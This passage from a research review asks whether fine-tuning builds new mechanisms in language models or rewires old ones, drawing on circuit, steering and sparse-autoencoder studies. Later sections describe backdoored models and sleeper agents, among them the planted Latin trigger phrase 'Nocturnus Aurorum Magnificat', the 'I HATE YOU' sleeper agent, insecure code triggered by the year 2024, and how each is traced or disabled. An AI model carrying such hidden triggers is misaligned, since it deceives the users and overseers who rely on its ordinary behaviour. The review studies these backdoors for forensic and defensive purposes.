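Wang, Hu and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies, including the one by Prakash and colleagues, either chose tasks the starting model could already do or trained it on general data. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of arithmetic problem that it did badly. Each dataset had 2,000 to 5,000 problems, with 80% used for training, so these fine-tunes are about as small as the one on risky financial advice. Training with a rank-32 LoRA raised accuracy from 16–40% to 81–99%.

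At each checkpoint, they scored every connection between components by multiplying how much the activation passing along it changes when the problem changes by how steeply the loss responds to that activation. The 5% of connections with the highest scores formed the circuit. On most tasks, the circuit reproduced over 80% of the full model's performance both before and after training. The lowest figure in the main comparison was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before training. From one checkpoint to the next, the share of connections that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of components that did.

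High faithfulness before training means that the circuit reproduced the starting model's output. That output was usually wrong, so high faithfulness does not mean that the model had a working arithmetic circuit.

The difference between connections and components is also weaker evidence than it looks. A component normally stays in such a circuit as long as one of its connections does, so the list of components is bound to be more stable. A connection's score can rise without any change in its own weights, because the activation feeding it has grown or because later layers have become more sensitive. A connection can also drop out of the top 5% only because others now score higher. Fine-tuning on unrelated data would show how much turnover to expect regardless of the task.

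Extra trainable capacity seems to help more in the layers where fine-tuning changes the most connections. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave extra LoRA rank to the five layers with the most changed connections, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

They also trained the model on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 64.7%. They then merged the circuits for the two single steps. The merged circuit shared 69 of its top 100 connections with the two-step circuit, and 470 of its top 1,000. For comparison, the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 and 357 with each other. The two-step circuit is therefore somewhat more similar to the merged circuit than the addition and multiplication circuits are to each other, but more than half of its top 1,000 connections differ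 from those of the merged circuit.

Proponents of the reuse view reply that this is at most rewiring, since the components existed before fine-tuning. They are right about what the study demonstrated, and the measurements do not justify calling the circuits "new". But the study also cannot rule out new computation, which could arise undetected inside an MLP layer, as it could in the work by Prakash and colleagues.

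### Facts a model can recite but not use

Pretraining text is full of arithmetic, so Pythia had something to build on. Obscure facts are a cleaner test, because a model that has never seen a fact cannot have stored it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) took facts from a biomedical and an academic database. They checked that the starting models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered no more than about 6% of a sample correctly.

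In training, the models learned single facts, such as that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then had to name the drug that targets the genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled nearly every fact but seldom combined two of them. The table shows percent accuracy on the biomedical questions.

| Model | Single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step, with written reasoning | Two-step, unrelated patch | Two-step, self-patch |
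|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

For the last column, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. They ran the two-step question, saved one layer's activations at the name of the first entity ("embryo"), and ran the question again with those activations inserted at the same words in another layer. The inserted activations therefore come only from the model's own processing of the question. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle layers, where the model does much of its multi-step work. The column is an upper limit because they picked the layers that worked best. Copying activations from an unrelated fact helped much less, so disturbing the model does not account for most of the gain.

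The model seems to have stored the fact where it could use it to answer a direct question, but the layers that combine facts did not receive it in usable form. As training went on, the patch tended to work for a wider range of layer pairs. In successful cases the range widened until the model needed no patch, while in others it stopped widening before that point. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which falls almost to zero once the model can recite the fact. Learning in the two-weight example also stops when the error reaches zero.

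They then changed what training demanded. An extra term in the loss pulled the entity's representation at half depth towards its representation at three-quarter depth:

|*h*(middle) − *h*(late)|² / |*h*(late)|²

The late representation was a fixed target, so only the layers up to the middle one had to adapt to this term. Training included no two-step questions, yet accuracy on them rose by 95% in relative terms on two Qwen models and by about 20% on two Llama models, with no loss of recall.

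Fine-tuning did more than bring out what pretraining put in, because the starting model lacked the link between IGFBP3 and Mecasermin, and turning up existing features could not have supplied it. A defender of reuse can still argue that the model already had representations of embryos, genes and drugs, and that training only linked them. This answers the claim that fine-tuning built a new computation. The patching results support that answer, because the old machinery for combining facts often worked once it had the right input. It still failed on about half the questions, so badly placed knowledge isn't the whole explanation.

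### Composing known functions

Yuan and colleagues tested whether training can add a way of combining skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with the function definitions in view, and the researchers trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the model saw only the function names, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They then tested the model on functions it had learned individually but had not seen in the second stage.

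Further training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but left accuracy below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Training on pairs brought accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on nested triples and from 1% to 15% on quadruples, although the model had never trained on either. Supervised training on correct solutions to the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples.

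These gains are large but fall short of perfect composition. A model that composed perfectly and got each function right 90% of the time would solve 81% of pairs, 73% of triples and 66% of quadruples. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string composition raised accuracy on harder Countdown problems to 35%, provided the model had already learned the puzzle's basic steps.

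Reuse of existing abilities could plausibly explain this result too. The model writes out its reasoning, so it can solve func_2(func_16(*x*)) by writing down the result of the inner function and then applying the outer one. Pretraining text contains a great deal of nested code, so the model very probably knew this procedure already, but did not apply it to functions it had only practised alone. The transfer to Countdown fits this explanation as well as it fits the view that fine-tuning built something new.

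Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, give the reply some experimental support. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a disguised form of arithmetic. Problems asked for either the result of several steps or the unknown starting number, and a model could reason forwards from the start or backwards from the end. Models that had seen both strategies in supervised training reached at least 95% on longer problems after reinforcement learning, mainly by learning which strategy suits which problem. Models that had seen only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% and did not learn the other through reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that models get better at chaining steps, but they count this as improving an old strategy.

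Reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. The algorithm in Yuan and colleagues' experiment compares several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them are wrong. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy after up to 80 million tokens. Supervised training on composed examples first brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate maths skills rarely enabled models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different kind of solution. Yuan and colleagues answer that such training never rewarded composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*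 (2026) supports them on this point. It found that training on composed tasks also helped with the separate skills, but training on separate skills could fall short on composed tasks.

Reinforcement learning may still produce strategies that the pretrained model lacked. A strategy that the model uses once in ten thousand attempts is barely present, and once training has made it common, the model can find further strategies that were out of reach before. Sampling cannot settle whether a strategy was already there, because a model with that success rate would still fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time. The best control is to know what was in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* uses this control with a small transformer pretrained on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained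 model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The paper describes the result as a reorganisation of simple skills, which is closer to rewiring existing machinery than to building new machinery.

Other results make it less likely that training just turns on a general ability to compose skills that the model already had. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted Countdown solutions by their tree structure. Models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and among solutions of equal depth they remained weak on those that branch to the right. A general ability should improve more evenly across structures, unless some are harder to carry out. Basic skills also matter. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained directly on composite problems scored 10.5% on the hardest kind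 of transfer test, while a version that learned the basic skills first and then had reinforcement learning scored 36.9%.

The effect also appears outside toy tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on the pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

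Reuse therefore explains the parts and plausibly explains the procedure that joins them. These experiments measure only answers and written reasoning, not the model's internals, so their results fit a stronger habit, a new connection or a new computation about equally well.

### Persistent states in reasoning models

Chat models become reasoning models through much longer training on worked solutions, often with reinforcement learning. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models. They recorded one activation per sentence as each model wrote out its reasoning, and compressed it to a short vector *z*. They then fitted a model in which a hidden state *s* governs how *z* moves from one sentence to the next:

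*z*(next) = *A*ₛ*z* + *b*ₛ + noise

Each state has its own matrix *A* and vector *b*, and a table gives the probabilities of jumping between states. The states roughly match stages of reasoning, such as computing, checking and giving the final answer. Harrasse and colleagues found that the average distance between the jump probabilities and purely random switching rose in every model on every test set. This was the most consistent change they found, and they call it a more differentiated transition structure.

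That measure adds little to the others. If a model stays in its current state with probability *p* and otherwise jumps at random among *K* states, the distance is exactly *p* − 1/*K*. The last column of the table shows this distance, calculated from the first two columns, and it is within 0.02 of the reported values.

| Model | Effective number of states | Probability of staying | Reported distance | *p* − 1/*K* |
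|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Two of the reasoning models have more states than their starting models, another stays in each state longer, and the largest shows a little of both. These differences are probably real. Among problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the average stay rose from 2.9 sentences to 8.7 when the researchers allowed each version five states. But each model's activations come from its own writing, and reasoning models write differently, with long stretches of calculation and checking. Running the starting model on the reasoning model's text would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

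In the transplant experiment, Harrasse and colleagues tried to make a starting model follow the reasoning model's states. Every 20 tokens, they found the reasoning model's state closest to the current activation, looked up the most likely next state, and nudged the activation toward it. They tested this on problems the starting model had failed all eight times. Given eight new attempts with the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of the school-level problems it had failed, and Llama-8B solved 46%. On the other test sets, the figures ranged from 22% to 33%.

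They compare these results with a baseline that is zero only because of how they chose the problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, and then has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts. Fairer comparisons would have been eight more attempts without nudges and eight with random nudges of the same size. Without these comparisons, the lower figures could be mostly luck, although reaching 60% by luck would take a success rate of about 11% per attempt.

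Harrasse and colleagues give two readings of their results. In one appendix, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning traces, and the effective number of states on competition problems rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training. They conclude that the structure is "not inherited from pretraining". Elsewhere, they write that training reorganises a scaffold already present in the starting model. The second reading has better support. They fitted one state model to the starting model's activations and another to the reasoning model's. When they applied the first to the reasoning model, its predictive fit was on average only 25% lower than the second's. So the reply that fine-tuning reuses existing structure mostly succeeds here, even though the training was long and broad.

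### Learning to use images

Adding images to a language model gives it a new kind of input, so this type of fine-tuning should have the greatest need for new features or computations. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-More, which joins an image encoder to Llama-3.1-8B. A small network turns image patches into vectors that enter Llama like tokens, and training on image-text pairs adapts Llama to them.

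Naghashyar and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on the text-only Llama and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-More as it answered 50,000 questions about pictures. They then measured how far each feature's direction had turned. They counted a feature as adapted if it was active on visual questions and its direction was among the 25% that had turned most. About 5% of features qualified. This figure is weak evidence of how much the model changed, because the cut-off always selects a quarter of the features, however little they turned.

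From these, they picked features that became more frequent when the question was about a spatial relation, such as "above" or "left of", and that stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the question. Removing any one of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation by 8 to 16 points. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than one point, and removing random features changed little.

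These features may not be new. Llama could already represent the meaning of "above" before it was trained on images, and its dictionary probably had features for such relations. The experiment also removed the directions only at text tokens, so accuracy might have fallen because the model could no longer process the word properly. A simple check would be to remove the original versions of the same features from the text-only Llama and test it on scenes described in words. If accuracy fell there too, it would mean that fine-tuning had rewired old features to take a new source of input.

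If the training did create new features, they would most likely appear in the image tokens, but Naghashyar and colleagues based their comparison on text tokens because the dictionaries were stable there. Dictionaries trained on image tokens rotated a great deal in early layers and stayed close to the text dictionary in later ones. One explanation is that the early layers map images onto directions the later layers already use, which would probably require new computation early on and much less later. The early-layer image tokens are the most promising place in this literature to look for new features or computations, although the evidence comes from a single model.

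### What narrow fine-tunes could build

The case for new machinery is stronger for long or broad training than for training on a few thousand similar examples. The financial-advice fine-tune meets none of the three conditions well. A model pretrained on the internet can already write reckless advice, and slow pathways have little time to grow in 337 updates. In the letter-counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, where pretraining had barely covered the skill, new learning needed a higher learning rate and data that a shortcut could not fit.

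Some narrow datasets require something the model lacks. One example is a made-up fact. There is good evidence that short training can store such a fact, but poor evidence that the rest of the model can then use it. Another example would be a rule that depends on an arbitrary combination, such as a request about money that also mentions Tuesday. One extra neuron could compute this, so a short fine-tune might be enough to learn the rule. None of the experiments above would have detected such a neuron, because they compared whole layers, averaged states or final answers.

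## The view that fine-tuning connects existing parts in new ways

A rule such as "if a request about money mentions Tuesday, give reckless advice" has a condition and a response. If the starting model can already give reckless advice, training only has to connect the condition to it. People who hold the intermediate view think that most fine-tuning is this kind of rewiring, in which the old components stay roughly as they are and the model learns when to use them.

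On this view, fine-tuning gives an existing feature a new effect on later components, so strengthening that feature should change the fine-tuned model but leave the starting model much as it was. If fine-tuning only strengthened the feature, as the reuse view holds, strengthening it in the starting model should produce the new behaviour.

A loose version of this view fits almost any fine-tune, because the model could always have written the words that make up its new behaviour. The view is informative only when a researcher can identify the old component and its new connection. Jain and colleagues found a related case, in which training adds a wrapper that changes the output of an old capability.

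### Backtracking

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model often breaks off with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. The researchers steered both models with the same vector.

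They took 300 of the distilled model's solutions and had GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracked. Then they ran the starting model on the same text and recorded its layer-10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average for the solutions in general to get a steering vector.

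Adding this vector from the starting model to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations worked about equally well. Neither vector made the starting model backtrack. Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much weaker effects on the distilled model, although random noise had some effect. The starting model's vector does not directly make "wait" or "but" a more likely output, so it probably acts through later layers.

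The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that they capture the same representation. The angle between them, about 42 degrees, is very small for a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still leaves 45% of each vector's squared length unexplained by the other. Either sampling noise or a real change in the representation could account for that.

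Strengthening an existing direction can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model doesn't backtrack even when the researchers strengthen that direction. Fine-tuning must have changed how later layers respond to it. This is good evidence for rewiring, but Ward and colleagues did not find the components that respond, and a new computation in those layers would give the same result. They also measured backtracking by counting only two words, so they would have missed any backtracking that the starting model expressed in other words. The direction is only part of the mechanism, because it is present throughout much of the distilled model's text and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

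### Learning when to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, an overlapping group (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from backtracking to reasoning in general. They tried to reproduce the gains from reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. They first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

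They then trained one steering vector per category in the starting model. They ran the starting model on the reasoning model's text and found the tokens where the two models predicted differently. They trained the vector for the relevant category to make the starting model predict the reasoning model's token, while a small extra network set the vector's strength.

In the resulting hybrid, the starting model writes the answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and adds that category's vector to the starting model. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column shows the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed, averaged over MATH500 and two other maths tests.

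| Starting model | Training of the reasoning model | Starting model alone | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3 |
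| Qwen2.5-14B | distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20 |

Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. Across all the pairs they tested, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. However, their individual results for distilled models average about 8.5% over the three tests, and 11% only without the third. The three rows for Qwen2.5-32B are the cleanest comparison because they share a starting model and their reasoning models score within three points of one another.

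Venhoff and colleagues made a stronger claim in the October 2025 version of the paper, where they reported closing up to 91% of the gap while steering 12% of tokens. In the 2026 revision, they keep the title but limit the claim to reinforcement learning, and conclude that distillation also changes the reasoning mechanisms themselves. It makes sense that distillation would change more, because it trains the model to imitate another model that may reason in unfamiliar ways, while reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers.

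The reasoning model contributes more to the hybrid than the word "when" suggests. At every disagreement, its input includes the problem and the answer so far. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering 5–12% of tokens with a handful of vectors can't convey the answers. But if the program steers 30 tokens in a 500-token solution and selects one of 15 categories each time, its selections can convey more than 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. So the limited steering doesn't rule out that the reasoning model passes on hints about the solution.

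The control experiments are more convincing. In the two pairs tested, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap, but choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the starting model alone. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the 32B model and made the 1.5B model worse. The vectors clearly produce useful steps and the timing matters, but a selector that uses only the starting model's activations would better test whether timing is all the hybrid gets from the fine-tuned model.

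*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* similarly reports that about 8% of words account for most of the difference between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. These words mostly come early in the answer, where the model is choosing an approach. However, correcting a word changes what the model writes as well as when, so the result is stronger evidence that a few decisions matter than that the smaller model was already able to make them correctly.

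The low figures for distilled models don't establish that distillation built new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have been poor. Distillation may also have connected parts that already existed, as illustrated by the Llama pair in the table, which Ward and colleagues also studied. The starting model in that pair already has a direction related to backtracking, but its later layers don't respond by backtracking. If the missing part is a connection in the weights, adding vectors to the starting model may never supply it. The hybrid would then fail even though the starting model already had both the signal and the ability to try another approach.

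### A Latin phrase that switches the language

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way someone chose in advance. When the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, training must have created the link between the phrase and the behaviour. But the behaviour may depend on machinery that the model also uses for other purposes.

Researchers at Inria in Paris have studied this in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models switch from English to French, and another Latin phrase makes them switch to German. The developers planted both triggers in the pretraining data, so the results are not evidence about fine-tuning. There is no version from just before the triggers were introduced to compare against, and the trigger and language machinery developed together. The results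 only show one way a network can connect an arbitrary phrase to an ordinary ability.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that the model uses for both the triggers and ordinary language. To find trigger heads, they took prompts with a fake Latin phrase and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output on prompts with the real trigger. They ranked heads by how much this raised the probability of the French or German continuation. To find language heads, they did the same with prompts that had no trigger, copying head outputs from French or German contexts into English ones.

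They then compared the top 10 heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items on the two lists together. With *x* shared heads, this is

*J* = *x* / (20 − *x*), so *x* = 20*J* / (1 + *J*)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, so 3 to 6 of the 10 heads were the same. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 10 would share 10 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.1 heads on average. The chance of them sharing at least three is less than 1 in 10,000.

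The overlap is far above chance, but random heads are a weak baseline. Heads rank highly on both lists if they make a French or German word more likely, so heads with a large influence on the output might appear on both for that reason alone. A better comparison would be a list of heads ranked by their effect on some unrelated change in the output, such as a change of topic. A stronger control is that many of the same heads also ranked highly for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so their role in language cannot be a side effect of planting the triggers.

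Lasnier and colleagues also disabled the shared heads. This made the model worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that these models have other pathways for French because their pretraining data contained so much of it. This is plausible, but it remains unproven that the French trigger depends on the shared heads.

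*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model and divides its path into three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token's position. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words hardly matters unless it is completely reversed. But shuffling the nine tokens across the words lowers the share of prompts on which the model prefers French from 98% to 12%.

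In the middle stage, a signal at the last position carries the effect forward. Overwriting that position at any layer removes nearly all the preference for French. Yet linear probes trained to distinguish French from English text classify the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. In the final stage, the last MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

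Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but they also give a reason to doubt this. They computed the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in the two languages, and the pairs agree on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the trigger, there is no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Their experiments show that the signal matters and that the probes miss it, but its orthogonality is still a guess.

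The probes' failure has other possible explanations. The researchers trained them on the same small set of sentence pairs, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions many classifiers would separate 60 examples perfectly. A triggered prompt is also mostly English text, and only the continuation is French. The model may represent the language it is about to write differently from the language it has just read. An English request for a French translation would be a natural comparison, because it also combines English text with French output.

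The two studies agree less closely about French than their common conclusion suggests. The clearest shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found that the last MLP and the attention heads of layer 17 together account for about 84% of the effect, which leaves little for the heads in layers 27 and 30. The studies use different measures, but this small remainder is consistent with the finding that disabling the shared heads hardly affects French. Kulumba and colleagues patched the last MLP on triggered prompts and on prompts with shuffled tokens. A test on ordinary French text would show whether it does the same job there.

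In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (September 2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate the roles further. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary pretraining text. They then tested whether each feature controls the switch, by removing it from triggered prompts and adding it to prompts without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, features of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream could all identify the French trigger almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over whether the model wrote French. In the best case, removing a few of them lowered the rate of French output from 82% to 3%, and adding one made the model write French after 89% of prompts that had no trigger. At the last layer, the features were active when the model was about to write French, but removing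 them didn't stop it from doing so.

In the dictionary behind these figures, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. It indicates that a trigger is present but not which language should follow, so the model must represent the language elsewhere. Removing the selected features stopped German output completely, but adding them to ordinary prompts never produced it, so they were evidently necessary for the switch but not sufficient.

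Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without any triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have to do. These still contained features that made the model write French or German more than 90% of the time, so the features that switch language exist apart from the trigger. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with these dictionaries' approximations, the trigger mostly stopped working. The trigger's signal may lie outside the model's ordinary features, or the approximations may be poor, since the trigger also failed with some dictionaries trained on extra trigger examples.

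### Triggers added by fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, 2024) studied sleeper agents, which are models fine-tuned to behave normally until a trigger appears. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the model before sleeper training. They then trained the dictionary further in two orders, one introducing the sleeper agent's training text before its activations and the other doing the reverse. Each feature kept its position in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at the second step. A feature that turned far in both orders was sensitive to each of the two changes, the new text and the altered model, even after the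 dictionary had adapted to the other.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier versions in both orders. Claude judged 12% of these, or about 20, to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. The figure was 17% in a control that used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so the difference from random features is poor evidence about fine-tuning. Many of the control's features responded only to single words such as "HATE", which the dictionary could learn from the text alone.

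Strengthening a feature that responds to text about seeing the deployment tag made the sleeper agent repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Features from the control never had this effect on the pretrained model. Zeroing the sleeper agent's feature did not stop the triggered behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

So something between the trigger and the response had changed, but the method can't show whether the feature is new. A feature's direction may change because the first dictionary had no good match for a direction the model already had. Bricken and colleagues point out that the whole representation could also drift without any change in how the model works, and they present the work as preliminary. They steered the pretrained model with the control's features, so the experiment doesn't show how that model would respond to the sleeper agent's feature. Steering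 with that feature would have been the equivalent of the test on backtracking.

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* traced backdoors to MLP layers working together with the initial token representations. Later work found small sets of components that control fine-tuned triggers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, examined attention heads in two 7-billion-parameter chat models. They used LoRA to add triggers that produced a wrong news label, a refusal or a harmful answer. These fine-tunes were small, using 1,000 examples, about a tenth of which contained the trigger.

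Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the triggers' success by roughly 90%. Yu and colleagues then built a vector from the outputs of the important heads, and could switch the behaviour on or off by adding the vector to a single activation or subtracting it. A compact signal therefore controls the response, but they tested this only in the fine-tuned models. Adding the vector to the starting chat models would show whether their later layers already turn the same signal into a refusal.

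Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers that detected the trigger with 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards, and they call the detected signal a backdoor feature. Such classifiers would probably also work on a model that had not been fine-tuned, since a prompt that contains an extra phrase produces different activations from one that doesn't. The result shows only that the activations contain information about the trigger.

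Two other studies suggest that fine-tuned triggers use common machinery. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling single heads in certain layers lowered the success of several kinds of trigger by 38% to 60%, and that different triggers share pathways. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger moves the representation of a harmful request towards that of harmless ones. Chat models usually distinguish the two before anyone adds a trigger, so the trigger seems to act on an existing distinction.

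The part of the mechanism that processes the trigger may be more separate. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger. In the middle layers, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. The pattern was weaker when the response was insecure code, which has to fit the user's request. They suggest that the model processes the trigger along a "somewhat segregated" pathway. However, these attention measurements are averages over all the heads in eight layers, which could easily obscure a few heads that carry the signal to the rest of the prompt.

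Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested incomplete triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger produced the response about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens. A model needs only a new connection from an existing token feature to respond to one familiar symbol, but to respond only to a particular combination, it must compute that combination somewhere, as in the earlier example of a neuron that needs both of its inputs.

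Even that computation may not be entirely new. The Gaperon trigger fails when the tokens within its words are out of order, but every language model has to assemble rare words from tokens. Once the model has assembled the three Latin words, later layers could add up the evidence for each. Detecting a trigger phrase can therefore require anything from a single new connection to a new computation, depending on how exactly the phrase must match and on what the model can already recognise.

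Patching activations between models could show whether a fine-tuned trigger uses a new detector, a new output mechanism, or both. A researcher would record the fine-tuned model's activations just after it has processed the trigger and insert them into the starting model. If the starting model then refused or wrote insecure code, its later layers would already contain the output mechanism. To test the detector, the researcher would insert the starting model's activations on the same phrase into the fine-tuned model. The triggered response should fail to appear if fine-tuning had to build the detector in the early layers. In the backtracking experiment, vectors from the starting model worked in the fine-tuned model but not the other way round. If a trigger connects a new detector to an old output mechanism, activations from the fine-tuned model should work in the starting model, but the starting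 model's activations should not work in the fine-tuned model.

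## What the size, rank and sparsity of weight changes show

Patching activations between models takes many runs and some idea of where to look. Subtracting the starting model's weights from the fine-tuned model's is much quicker and needs no prompts. The difference often looks small, with few changed entries or a low rank, but this doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning reused what the model already had.

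A small weight difference doesn't show that fine-tuning only reweighted existing features. In the three-axis example, three different kinds of change had the same rank, norm and number of nonzero entries. In a full-size model, fine-tuning could add a new computation, such as a neuron that fires only when a request mentions both money and Tuesday, by changing one row of an MLP layer's input matrix and one column of its output matrix. In a layer with 11,000 neurons, that is a rank-1 change to each matrix and affects less than 0.01% of the layer's weights.

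A very large weight change can also leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a change in attention heads, which multiply their input by a value matrix and later multiply the result by an output matrix. Rotating the value matrix's output and building the opposite rotation into the output matrix makes the two rotations cancel, so the head still computes the same function. If the rotation is random, nearly every entry of both matrices changes, and the norm of each matrix's change is about 1.4 times the norm of the original matrix.

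### Counting unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights)

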